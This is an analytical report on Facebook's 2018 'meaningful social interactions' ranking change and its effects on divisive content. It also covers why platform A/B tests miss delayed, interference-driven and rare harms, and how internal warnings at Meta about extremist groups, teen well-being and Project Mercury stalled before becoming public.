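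Political parties have reasons to blame an algorithm for their own attacks, and outside data from Poland only partly support them. The data are better evidence of a change in which posts spread than of a change in the parties' behavior. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, examined posts on the parties' official pages and found that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections, and Law and Justice, the governing party, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Facebook's report doesn't name the party it describes, so it may be neither of these, and much of the fighting happened away from official pages.

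Constella Intelligence, a risk-protection firm, found 43% more insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and society over the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. These figures are harder to use because the clashes themselves could explain the increase.

In the same month as the report on parties, a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. Colleagues later focused on downstream MSI and found in tests that reducing it for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020, about a year after the proposal and more than two years after the launch.

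Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change beyond civic and health posts and a few countries such as Ethiopia and Myanmar. In an April 2020 memo, she told colleagues that he was open to testing the idea, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In 2018, Facebook had used MSI as a proxy for its stated goal of better contact between people. By 2020, staff who thought they could improve the feed had to show that their changes would not materially lower MSI.

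Facebook corrected a different problem with MSI much faster, in less than nine months. In April 2018 staff found that the metric was reducing the number of daily Facebook users on Android phones in India. By the end of September the company had identified 11 countries where it used a mixture of MSI and recommended videos. Daily users are easier to count than political hostility, and the company was already watching for a drop in them.

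The public learned of the warnings in mid-September 2021, about 44 months after the change and three years after the summer surveys. CJR's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021), published on 16 September, describes the News Feed story as the Journal's third that week. In August, Facebook had announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. The public could not read the ranking documents until 2 May 2022, when Gizmodo released 37 of them, according to *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues.

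Some of the documents are stronger evidence than others. A former Facebook employee told Platformer that anyone at the company could post about anything, often with little context, and that most people in the discussion threads had no part in decisions. Because names were removed, outsiders often cannot tell an expert from a bystander. That is a good reason to discount one employee's comment that Facebook had polarized their mother. The problem matters less for the test results, or for Stepanov's memo, since she was describing a meeting about her own team's proposals.

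### The benefits and Facebook's defence

By Facebook's own measures, MSI worked. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. A November 2019 research note described MSI as "beneficial for most metrics" during 2018, including likes and comments between users, revenue, and time spent on the News Feed. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Both accounts may be right if people spent more time in the feed and less elsewhere on Facebook. But in early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI was no longer an effective way to increase visits.

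Some of the benefits went to users. According to one internal memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than material from distant acquaintances. Hagey and Horwitz wrote that the harm from favouring reshares and comments outweighed these benefits.

When the documents came out, Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* quoted a company spokesperson: "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." Facebook gave staff a longer response that autumn in a memo, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*. The company argued that political polarization in the United States began rising decades before social media and has fallen in several countries where many people use social media. It added that polarizing posts also circulate on WhatsApp and iMessage, which do not rank messages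 by algorithm. It also said that research inside and outside the company had supported the change, and that hate speech was down to about 0.05% of what people saw. Facebook did acknowledge that users were now more likely to come across posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views.

These are good arguments against the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarization. Facebook's own researchers had made a narrower claim, that the new weights gave publishers and parties more reason to post divisive material. That can be true even if polarization began rising decades earlier. A low rate of hate speech doesn't refute it either, since BuzzFeed's list and an ordinary attack on a political opponent are not hate speech. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to answering the researchers when he told the Journal that people will exploit any optimization in some way and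 that Facebook had a team to limit the damage, but Zuckerberg had restricted that team's proposals.

### What outside studies found

The change reduced publishers' traffic, as Facebook had said it would. According to Comscore, traffic fell between the second half of 2017 and the first half of 2018 by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News, 46% at the right-wing site Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site for local forums. Breitbart's loss suggests that the change did not simply benefit the angriest outlets, although total traffic depends on much besides Facebook's ranking.

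Shaw's *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* used better data, Meta's records of how American users of different political leanings engaged with news articles from 2017 to 2019. The gap in engagement between unreliable and reliable outlets was steady before the update, then jumped in favour of the unreliable ones when it arrived. Shaw attributes this to homophily, the tendency for people to be connected to others who share their views, which the update increased by favouring posts from closer connections. For each 1% rise in homophily, the gap grew by 0.41%, and users' preference for news that matched their politics, among the articles they saw, grew by 0.46%. Shared articles also became slightly more divisive, but Shaw is more cautious about that result because a language model scored the divisiveness.

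The timing of the jump is strong evidence that the update mattered. The homophily explanation is less certain, because the same update changed the points for comments and reshares, and those changes may have helped unreliable outlets without any change in homophily. Studies of this kind also have to separate the effects of ranking from changes in how much news publishers post and in how users engage with everything else, a problem that *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists as unresolved.

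Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, studied the Facebook pages of more than a thousand local American parties. In the first half of 2019, total shares of Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of Democratic parties, although the Democrats posted more often. They found no such shift on other platforms. But using a statistical model, they estimated that the shift happened near the end of 2018, almost a year after the MSI launch. Facebook made many later adjustments to the formula, and one of those could be responsible. Reuning acknowledged that nobody could identify the cause without seeing the algorithm, in a post quoted in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*.

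Only Germano and colleagues, in a 2026 paper, tried to measure the effect on people's politics. In their model, a click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a click followed by a like or share adds 1 + η. Facebook in effect raised η in 2018. A higher η lifts extreme items if people with extreme views like and share more than moderates do, which the model assumes for political news. Where sharing is unrelated to extremity, as with reviews of a service, a higher η can help good information rise.

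They tested the prediction on 26,558 responses to Italian opinion polls between June 2017 and June 2018. They compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not, before and after the update. The share of internet users placing themselves outside the moderate centre rose by 4.6 percentage points more than the share of non-users, from an overall level of 36%. That category is mild, since it includes anyone who chose "left" over "centre-left". Hostility between supporters of different parties also rose, by 0.067 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.57. This is a small effect of about 0.12 standard deviations, although the paper's text gives 0.9.

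The polls had no questions about Facebook, so Germano and colleagues used internet use as a proxy. Italy also held a general election in March 2018, and the rise in extremism became statistically clear only in the third month after the update. Germano and colleagues got slightly larger estimates when they dropped January to March. But the remaining months all come after the election, which may have affected internet users differently from people who rely on television.

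Their American data, from Pew surveys between 2016 and 2019, allow a closer comparison, between Facebook users and users of other social media. The researchers again report a rise in extremism. But people chose which sites to use, and Facebook users may have been changing for other reasons. Facebook had the means to make a cleaner comparison. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists an internal document about surveying a 2018 ranking "holdout", meaning users left on an older version for comparison.

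## Why did the companies' own experiments not settle the matter sooner?

Facebook could leave some users on an older ranking because it runs experiments constantly. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities. It reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, and that Meta runs hundreds of thousands. But most of these tests measure only whether a change makes people use the service more over the next week or two, so a harmful ranking can easily pass.

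### What the tests measured

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes how companies usually decide whether to launch a feature. They compare clicks, impressions (the number of items shown) and some content-quality scores over one or two weeks. Teams also track impressions, daily users and quality over six to twelve months, comparing users who received their changes with a holdout group that never did. A change that makes people regret how they spent the evening need not lower any of these numbers, and may raise some.

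Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of how this happens. They assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy, but it goes wrong by treating what people do as a record of what they want. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

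In the model, a user views items one after another and has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". When it does, the user carries on without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. On average:

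items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit when the user still wants to be there, and the second covers the part afterwards, when only impulse keeps the user going. Each item in that second part adds to engagement but provides no benefit and lowers the user's own valuation of the visit by W. If the net value of a visit would be negative, the reflective self does not open the app.

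The platform can log the number of items viewed but not their value to the user. Suppose that v is 3 and W is 1, and compare four versions of a feed:

| Version of the feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish | 4/5 | 4/5 | 9 | 6 |
| Interesting for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 4/5 | 10/11 | 15 | 0 |

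A/B tests against the original would show the same 80% rise in viewing for the second and third versions, even though the user loses 40% of the value with the second and gains 80% with the third. The last row illustrates a general result in the model: if a platform can change only the moreishness of its content, the setting that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no value, and any further increase makes the user quit. A company that raised p in small steps would therefore see one successful test after another, and then a sudden loss of users.

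Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that engagement and value can diverge for reasons other than moreishness. Content can hold a person's interest for longer while giving less value per item, as when someone has to watch a long series of instructional videos because nobody made a short one.

The model shows what could happen, but it contains no data on whether YouTube or Facebook users were in the second or third row of the table. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, which not everyone would accept. It may be too optimistic in assuming that users correctly estimate what a visit will be worth, and so never keep returning to an app that makes them worse off on average. Real people may misjudge what a visit is worth.

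There is some evidence that people engage with content they don't approve of. Cunningham and colleagues quote a 2018 post in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that content tends to draw more engagement as it comes close to breaking Facebook's rules, even from people who later say they dislike it. Facebook knew about the dislike because it had asked people, whereas a test that counted only clicks and comments would have scored the same content as an improvement.

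### Short tests and delayed effects

Most industry experiments last two weeks or less. That is long enough to see whether people click on something new, but not whether they tire of it, come to distrust it or form a habit.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google studied this problem in "ads blindness", the gradual decline in clicks on ads among people who see poor ads on the search page. An invented example with exaggerated numbers shows why a short test misses it. A search page carries two ads, and people click on 5% of the ads they see, which makes 100 clicks per 1,000 searches. Google adds a third ad for a random group of users. In the first week, that group makes 150 clicks per 1,000 searches, and the change looks like a success. Over three months, these users learn to ignore ads and their click rate falls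 to 3%, so they make 90 clicks per 1,000 searches, fewer than they made with two ads.

Running the test for longer doesn't fully solve the problem, because the immediate effect of the third ad changes with the season and with every other update to the page, which can hide a small learned effect. So Hohnhold and colleagues added a "post-period", in which both groups see the same page again after the test ends. Any remaining difference must come from what they experienced earlier. In the example, when both groups go back to two ads, the users who had three make 60 clicks per 1,000 searches and the others make 100, so the learned blindness is the difference of 40 clicks.

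A post-period produces no results until the test is over, which can take months. To track users' learning during the test, the researchers ran a second experiment alongside the first, showing the new page each day to a fresh random sample of users for that day only. Each day, both groups saw the same new page, but only the first had been seeing it for weeks. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved gradually toward a new level. In 2011 Google changed its ad ranking to account for such effects. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years, which the researchers say had a positive effect on both users and the business.

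Facebook sent some users only the most relevant notifications and followed them for more than a year. According to Sigerson and colleagues, these users at first spent less time on Facebook than the control group, but after a year they were spending more. Managers who judged the change by its first weeks would have gone back to sending more notifications.

Filters for low-quality content have produced the same pattern. Facebook removed some of its quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users, and the measures against clickbait and "ad farms" turned out to matter most. After a month, the group was more active by most metrics, with impressions up around 0.4%, but after two years it was less active than other users. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, and watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above that of a holdout group after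 three months. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* describes a similar effect in search engines, where worse results make people search more at first, because they have not found what they wanted, but later drive them away.

Such reversals seem to be unusual. Most people at the workshop thought companies and researchers write about them so often because they are interesting. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But Sigerson and colleagues say reversals are more common in some areas, including changes to content quality, which matter most here. They add that systematic public evidence is scarce, partly because companies run long tests on only a few selected changes.

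Tests more often get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. Participants said that a ranking change takes around a month to have half its final effect on the number of daily users. If the effect grows along the kind of curve Google found for ads, the company would see a little over a quarter of the final effect on the last day of a two-week test.

### Predicting the long run

Companies cannot wait a year for each of thousands of tests, so they use a surrogate, a metric they can measure in the first week that should predict the outcome they care about. Suppose that in past tests, every 1% rise in saved posts during the first week went with a 0.2% rise in active users six months later. The company would then estimate that a new feature that raised first-week saves by 2% would raise active users by 0.4%. The simplest surrogate is the first week's effect on the long-run metric itself,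 and Sigerson and colleagues report that more elaborate ones often do no better.

A short-term metric can fail as a stand-in for a long-term outcome because the correlation between them was never causal. People with a lot of free time click more this week and remain active next year, but making someone click more doesn't give them more free time. At Pandora, an internet radio service, researchers compared the results of a 21-month randomized experiment on advertising with estimates based on ordinary usage data. The estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

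A stand-in can also stop working once a company begins to target it. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform that finds that activity on day 7 correlates with activity on day 60. If the platform starts notifying everyone every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, but the platform no longer has reason to expect activity on day 60 to rise too. A rule learned from tests of notifications may also mislead a company that applies it to ranking.

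Recent work at Pinterest shows that the method of analysis can change whether a behaviour looks like a good sign. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour on a single day that would predict which infrequent users would become regular ones, as about 4% did. Clicks on pins predicted a higher chance of regular use when the researchers compared them with the user's own history, but a lower chance once they allowed for how many pins the user had seen. Saving pins and following one pin to related ones predicted a higher chance under both methods. When Pinterest rewarded this deeper activity in its ranking, A/B tests showed gains in engagement and retention.

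But Pinterest was still trying to predict whether people would come back. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Xu, Chung and colleagues at Google, made the same choice. It noted that researchers were still working out how to define a good long-term experience, and focused on whether users revisit the platform. Return visits are a better measure than clicks, since dissatisfied people often leave, but they cannot distinguish a service that people value from one that they have trouble giving up. Pinterest's engineers call the path from pin to pin a "rabbit hole" and reward the ranking for leading users into one that they explore at length. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues, a long path could come from a high q or a high p. Predicting next year's usage more accurately therefore does little to reveal harm, because usage does not measure it.

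### A reminder to go to sleep

A long test can also reveal changes in the recommender itself, which learns from what users do during the experiment. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign by one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips of under thirty seconds telling viewers that it was late and time for bed. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform gave these clips a small boost in the ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost ended for each user once one clip had appeared.

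During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Luo and colleagues followed 200,000 users for eight weeks after the campaign ended. Total use stayed about 1% higher for roughly six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Their explanation is that the clips prompted some users to show an interest in celebrities that the recommender had underestimated, and the recommender adjusted. In the following weeks, the treatment group's feeds contained larger shares of games, anime and sports, and smaller shares of topics like cars and books. Games, anime and sports tended to appeal to the same people as celebrity videos. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender does not control, hardly changed.

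This is good evidence that a brief intervention can have lasting effects, but the mechanism is less certain. Only 18% of the treatment group received a clip, so the figures imply that one short video nearly doubled late-night use among the people who saw it because of the campaign, which is a startlingly large effect. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the clips may have worked partly as advertising for the platform. A one-week test would have shown that the campaign had backfired, but the longer study was needed to show that the effect lasted after the campaign ended.

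### When everyone sees the same publishers

An A/B test assumes that what happens to one group does not affect the other. This assumption is often false on a social network, a problem statisticians call interference. Interference matters especially for the complaints about Facebook's MSI formula, because BuzzFeed and the European parties said the formula was changing what publishers and politicians chose to post.

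Publishers have little reason to respond to a small test. Imagine a page that can write its posts in a calm style or a hostile one. Under the old ranking, a calm post reaches 100,000 people and a hostile post reaches 80,000. Under a new ranking, a calm post would reach 60,000 and a hostile post 120,000. If the platform tests the new ranking on 1% of users, the page's expected audience is:

calm: 0.99 × 100,000 + 0.01 × 60,000 = 99,600

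hostile: 0.99 × 80,000 + 0.01 × 120,000 = 80,400

The people running the page keep posting in the calm style and probably notice nothing. The two styles reach equal numbers of people only when the new ranking covers a quarter of the audience. At full launch, the hostile style reaches twice as many people as the calm one, which gives them a strong reason to switch.

Suppose that 10% of all available posts are hostile and that the old ranking shows them in proportion, while the new ranking shows them 1.3 times as often. After the launch, enough pages change their style that the hostile share of all posts rises to 30%. The platform keeps 1% of users on the old ranking as a holdout group.

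| Comparison | Hostile posts under the old ranking | Hostile posts under the new ranking | Measured effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% test before the launch | 10% | 13% | 3 points |
| 1% holdout group after pages adapt | 30% | 39% | 9 points |

The launch raised the hostile share of a typical feed by 29 points, from 10% to 39%, but neither the test before the launch nor the holdout after it showed an increase close to that size. The test ran before the pages became more hostile. The holdout group read the same newly hostile pages as everyone else, so most of the harm affected both groups and canceled out of the comparison. A company could run both experiments perfectly and still conclude that its ranking had a small effect.

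Platform researchers know about this limitation. Hohnhold and colleagues note that an A/B test that randomizes users cannot capture how advertisers and publishers react. Several platforms have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that these experiments measured only the effects on viewers, not on producers or other users. The recommender can also cause interference because it trains on everyone's data, so data from the treatment group can change the control group's feeds, as Luo and colleagues note.

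Users also adapt in ways that a brief comparison misses. In *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Eckles (2021) imagines a user with a relative who constantly posts opposing political views. The algorithm shows the user a few of the political posts and most of the ones about family and fishing. A chronological feed would at first show many more of the political posts, but the user might then get fed up, unfollow the relative, and see fewer opposing views than before.

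A platform could reduce the problem by changing the ranking for whole countries, since most local publishers and political parties would then be subject to the same ranking. But it would have a few dozen countries to compare instead of millions of users, and an election or scandal in one of them could outweigh the effect of the ranking. Interference also complicates trials in which people quit social media while their friends stay on it.

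### Harms too rare for a small test

A harm can affect so few people that a test of ordinary size will miss it. Suppose that some serious outcome happens to 1 user in 10,000 during an experiment, and that a new ranking raises the rate by a fifth, to 1.2 in 10,000. A standard rule gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = 16 × r × (1 − r) ÷ d²

Here r is the usual rate, 0.0001, and d is the difference to detect, 0.00002. The factor of 16 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The formula gives almost exactly 4 million people per group.

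The groups must be this large for the increase to be distinguishable from chance. With 4 million people in each, the control group would have about 400 cases and the other group about 480. Chance alone often produces a gap of about 30, so a gap of 80 stands out. With 40,000 people in each group, the expected counts would be 4 and 4.8, which are too close to tell apart. To detect an increase of a tenth instead of a fifth, the company would need 16 million people per group.

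A large platform has that many users. The service that ran the sleep campaign has more than 400 million daily users, so 4 million is at most 1% of them. Outsiders have no comparable pool of users. The largest deactivation study up to that time, according to Nieman Lab, included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the Facebook sample would contain about two cases.

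An increase this small for each user can still affect many people. Among a billion users, a rise from 1 to 1.2 in 10,000 means 20,000 more cases. But the platform's logs do not record who has developed an eating disorder or received a threat at home, so staff would have to rely on surveys, or on traces such as searches and user reports. They would also have to deal with false alarms. If a company checked one outcome in each of 10,000 tests, and none of the tests had any real effect on it, about 500 would still appear to show one by chance.

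Effects that are common but slight are also hard to detect. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes can alter how often people say they have experienced things such as harassment, but seldom affect satisfaction, well-being or polarization enough to show up in a typical experiment. To detect a shift of one hundredth of a standard deviation in a survey score, a company would need about 160,000 answers from each group. If one person in a hundred replied, it would have to invite 16 million people per group. A company's statement that its tests found no effect on well-being therefore means little without the sample size.

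### What the companies could have measured

The companies had ways around several of these obstacles, such as surveying users. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how much they want to view and comparing the answers with how much they actually view. In the table of feeds, users of the more moreish version want to view five items but view nine, while users of the more interesting version want to view nine and do. A modest survey could therefore distinguish two versions that look identical in the engagement data.

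Platforms already had the tools to investigate these harms. Five of the seven platforms at the 2023 workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were surveying users about individual posts.

Facebook asked people whether posts were good or bad for the world, and a 2020 internal analysis found that the posts with the highest reach were more likely than average to be "bad for the world". Surveys have limits. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions of people's answers correlated at only about 0.2 with the real ones. Still, Facebook's 2018 surveys recorded complaints about the feed within about half a year of the MSI launch.

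The companies could also keep holdout groups for years. Facebook ran a nine-year experiment in which a random subset of users saw no ads in the feed, according to *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, 2025). Researchers then compared how much 53,083 people, some with ads and some without, valued Facebook, and found no significant difference between the two groups. The study was about advertising, but a company could use the same method to compare users who see different rankings.

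Experiments could also measure effects beyond what people did on the site. Before the 2012 US presidential election, Facebook ranked hard news higher for a random group of more than a million Americans. A preliminary analysis, which Eckles described to the Senate, concluded that the change increased political knowledge and voter turnout and altered some policy preferences.

Testing for harm raises an ethical problem, because some users have to receive the version that may be worse. Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment that denied users protection* (2026) reports that in 2021 and 2022 TikTok ran an experiment that denied some users a protection against "rabbit holes" of dangerous content, and that US senators later questioned the company about it. But a company that launches a new ranking without a holdout group exposes all its users to the same risk and learns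 less about the ranking's effects.

Interference is the companies' best excuse. Neither a survey nor a holdout group would have shown Facebook the full effect of MSI on what publishers and parties wrote, and Eckles told the senators that the effects of ranking are difficult to measure even with a company's private data. The excuse is much weaker for effects on users. In 2011, the year before YouTube switched to watch time, its owner Google was already measuring how months of exposure changed people's response to ads. YouTube could have used the same design to compare viewers after months under each ranking, and asked them about what they had watched and whether they were glad they had watched it.

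## What happened to warnings inside the companies, and how did they become public?

Meta sometimes studied whether its products were hurting people. Instagram's researchers surveyed tens of thousands of users about how the app made them feel, and in 2020 a team had some people stop using Facebook to see what would change. The public learned of such findings two to five years later.

| Finding | Known inside | Public | Delay | How it came out |
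| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook's suggestions lead to most joins of extremist groups | 2016 | May 2020 | About 4 years | Journalists' sources |
| Many teenagers say Instagram makes them feel worse | 2019 | September 2021 | About 2 years | Leak by a former employee |
| People report feeling better after a week without Facebook | September 2020 | November 2025 | About 5 years | Court filing |
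| 37% of teenagers in a survey pay little attention to how they use Instagram | 2023 | November 2025 | About 2 years | Court filing |

The table covers only Meta because far more of its documents are public, though YouTube's staff may have found just as much evidence of harm. The school districts whose lawsuit revealed the Facebook experiment are also suing Google, TikTok and Snap, but their allegations against those companies are less detailed, according to Carrier Management (2025).

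### Extremist groups on Facebook

In 2016 Monica Lee, a researcher at Facebook, found extremist content in more than a third of the large German political groups on the site. In a presentation, she attributed 64% of joins of extremist groups to Facebook's recommendation tools, mainly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover", and concluded that "our recommendation systems grow the problem". The Wall Street Journal disclosed the presentation in May 2020, along with a 2018 slide warning that Facebook's algorithms exploited people's attraction to divisiveness.

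The 64% figure is the share of people joining extremist groups who did so through a suggestion from Facebook. We can't tell from it how many of them would have found the group anyway. We also can't tell whether the tools favoured extremist groups, since suggestions may have produced a similar share of joins for gardening groups. Facebook could have answered both questions with an ordinary A/B test that withheld the suggestions from some users. But even without those answers, it could have stopped suggesting groups that it already considered extremist.

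The Journal also reported that Zuckerberg approved a related proposal to reduce the influence of extremely active users on what spread, but cut its strength by 80% and signalled that he did not want to see more proposals like it. Facebook replied that it had learned a lot since 2016 and had built a strong team to limit harmful content. The company stopped recommending political groups in the United States before the November 2020 election and made that policy permanent and worldwide in January 2021, more than four years after Lee's presentation and eight months after the article.

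### Instagram's surveys of teenagers

*Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment*, a brief that the school districts' lawyers filed on 21 November 2025, gives the fullest account of Instagram's research. The lawyers chose quotations to help win their case, but they also included the sample sizes, which matter for judging Meta's response.

In May and October 2019, Instagram surveyed 30,000 users about bad experiences on the app. Teenagers reported significantly more of them than adults did in 11 of 18 categories. In another survey, of 2,503 people aged 13 to 17, one in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. With that many respondents, chance would usually move the result by less than two percentage points. A survey of 22,410 users led to the line "we make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls", which later became famous.

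Some of these percentages describe smaller groups than they seem to. In the survey of 2,503 teenagers, 6% of those who had wanted to kill themselves said the feeling started on Instagram. If, hypothetically, one in ten respondents had felt that way, the 6% would be about 15 people. The finding is serious for an app with many millions of teenage users, but it is a rough estimate based on few answers.

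Meta published a rebuttal on 26 September 2021, twelve days after the Journal reported on the research, and later released annotated copies of two slide decks. Pratiti Raychoudhury, its head of research, wrote that some of the work relied on only 40 teenagers and that none of it measured cause and effect. She added that the one-in-three figure referred only to girls who already had body image issues. On 11 of 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram made it better than said it made it worse.

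Raychoudhury was right that teenagers' answers cannot establish causation, because a teenager who feels worse after using Instagram cannot know how the same week would have gone without it. Teenagers who said Instagram helped them cannot know this either, so their answers cannot show that the app is good for lonely girls. The point about 40 teenagers applies to some of the interviews and group discussions, but hardly to the surveys of thousands.

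The researchers were angry about the annotations. The researcher responsible for the two 2019 surveys wrote that the company was "making us sound incompetent", and a colleague asked why the company could not take responsibility for bad experiences it could do more to limit. Both had reason to defend their work, but their managers had commissioned the surveys to help decide what to fix, and criticized the methods in public only after the results leaked.

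### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Meta planned a study, code-named Project Mercury, that could provide causal evidence. It would ask a randomly chosen group of people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month while others kept using them. The survey firm Nielsen would help collect answers on well-being, polarization, news consumption and social life, and Meta would combine them with records from the apps and from participants' phones. Staff considered the design much better than those of outside studies.

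Meta began with pilot tests, in which participants who went a week without Facebook "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness, and social comparison", according to an internal presentation from September 2020. The school districts allege that Meta then buried the result by ending the project, publishing nothing, and telling staff that negative news coverage had biased the participants. Nick Clegg, then in charge of Meta's public affairs, asked whether media coverage could really explain the whole effect. One employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another worried that Meta would look like the tobacco companies that had kept quiet about the harms of cigarettes.

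Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. In a longer statement quoted by Legal Reader, he said Meta had designed the study to overcome "expectation effects" but had found in a pilot that the design did not work.

The problem Stone describes is real. In a drug trial, patients don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, but people who have given up Facebook know that they have. If they have read that social media is bad for them, they may expect to feel better and answer the survey accordingly:

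measured improvement = effect of leaving Facebook + effect of expecting to feel better

If people who quit report an improvement of 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, the true effect could be 0.4, or it could be 0.1 with the rest due to expectation. Simply comparing the two groups cannot distinguish these possibilities. Researchers can partly address this by asking people beforehand what they expect and checking whether sceptics improve too, or by measuring something that expectation is less likely to affect, such as how long their phones go unused at night.

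A company that finds such a flaw in a pilot may reasonably cancel the full study. But academic researchers have published deactivation studies with the same weakness and disclosed it, and Meta could have done that or tried a second design. Neither the school districts' account nor Stone's reply gives the number of participants or the size of the effects, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta abandoned a strong result or a weak one. Either way, the pilot measured the effect of leaving Facebook altogether, not the effect of its ranking.

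The school districts also accuse Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020 senators asked in writing whether Facebook could determine if heavier use among teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression, and they asked the same about anxiety. The company answered "No" to both. The Mercury result did not specifically concern teenage girls, so it doesn't directly contradict these answers. But the senators had asked only about a correlation, and a candid answer would have mentioned a 2019 presentation to Meta's staff, which reported that young people blamed Instagram for their anxiety and depression.

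### Why warnings stalled

Former employees and internal documents describe several obstacles, starting with the division of work. At Meta, different teams ran the models that ranked content by predicted engagement and the models that looked for content that broke the company's rules. A ranking team could therefore meet its targets while making more work for the safety team, which had to ask for changes to a product it did not control.

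The safety teams were also small. In October 2017 Instagram had 22 engineers working on safety and abuse for more than 850 million monthly users. In April 2019 an executive asked Zuckerberg for 24 more people to work on compulsive use and social comparison. Zuckerberg did not reply, and Adam Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, wrote that he did not expect Instagram to pay for it any time soon. Clegg asked Zuckerberg for more staff in August 2021, calling the work on well-being "both under-staffed and fragmented across teams", and submitted a cheaper version in November. According to the school districts' brief, he got no additional staff either time.

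Proposals that reached testing then had to meet engagement requirements. Companies often set "guardrail" metrics for an experiment, which a new feature must not make much worse. TikTok used time spent in the app as a guardrail when it tested a screen-time tool for minors, so a tool meant to help them spend less time in the app could pass only if they kept spending about as much time there.

In Project Daisy, Meta tested hiding "like" counts on Instagram. Researchers found that this significantly reduced how often people compared their likes with other people's, but it also reduced advertising revenue by 1% and time spent by 0.29%. Staff described the results as "pretty negative to FB metrics", and Meta did not make hidden counts the default.

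The brief leaves out evidence that weakens this example. According to the Journal's 2021 article on Instagram, the team told Zuckerberg in 2020 that it had seen no change in overall well-being. Managers thus had to weigh a clear but narrow benefit against a 0.29% fall in viewing time. Instagram's logs could detect a fall that small, but a survey could easily miss a worthwhile improvement in well-being. If managers demand strong evidence of both effects, they will tend to keep whichever design does better on the measures in the logs.

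Other rules worked against safety more directly. Managers did not let one team test turning on break reminders by default for new teenage users. They called the change a "one-way door", because withdrawing a safety feature after launch would look bad. Another internal document allowed ranking changes to worsen a safety metric by up to 0.24% for teenagers but only 0.1% for users in general. Meta's expert conceded that the higher limit might protect teenagers less than it should.

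In 2019, a researcher recommended that teenagers' accounts be private by default, and Meta asked its growth team to estimate the effect on engagement. The team warned that the change would "smash engagement" and later predicted a loss of 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. Instagram began making new accounts private by default for people under 16 in July 2021, almost two years after the recommendation. As with the memos about MSI, staff had to justify the effect on usage of a change they expected to help users.

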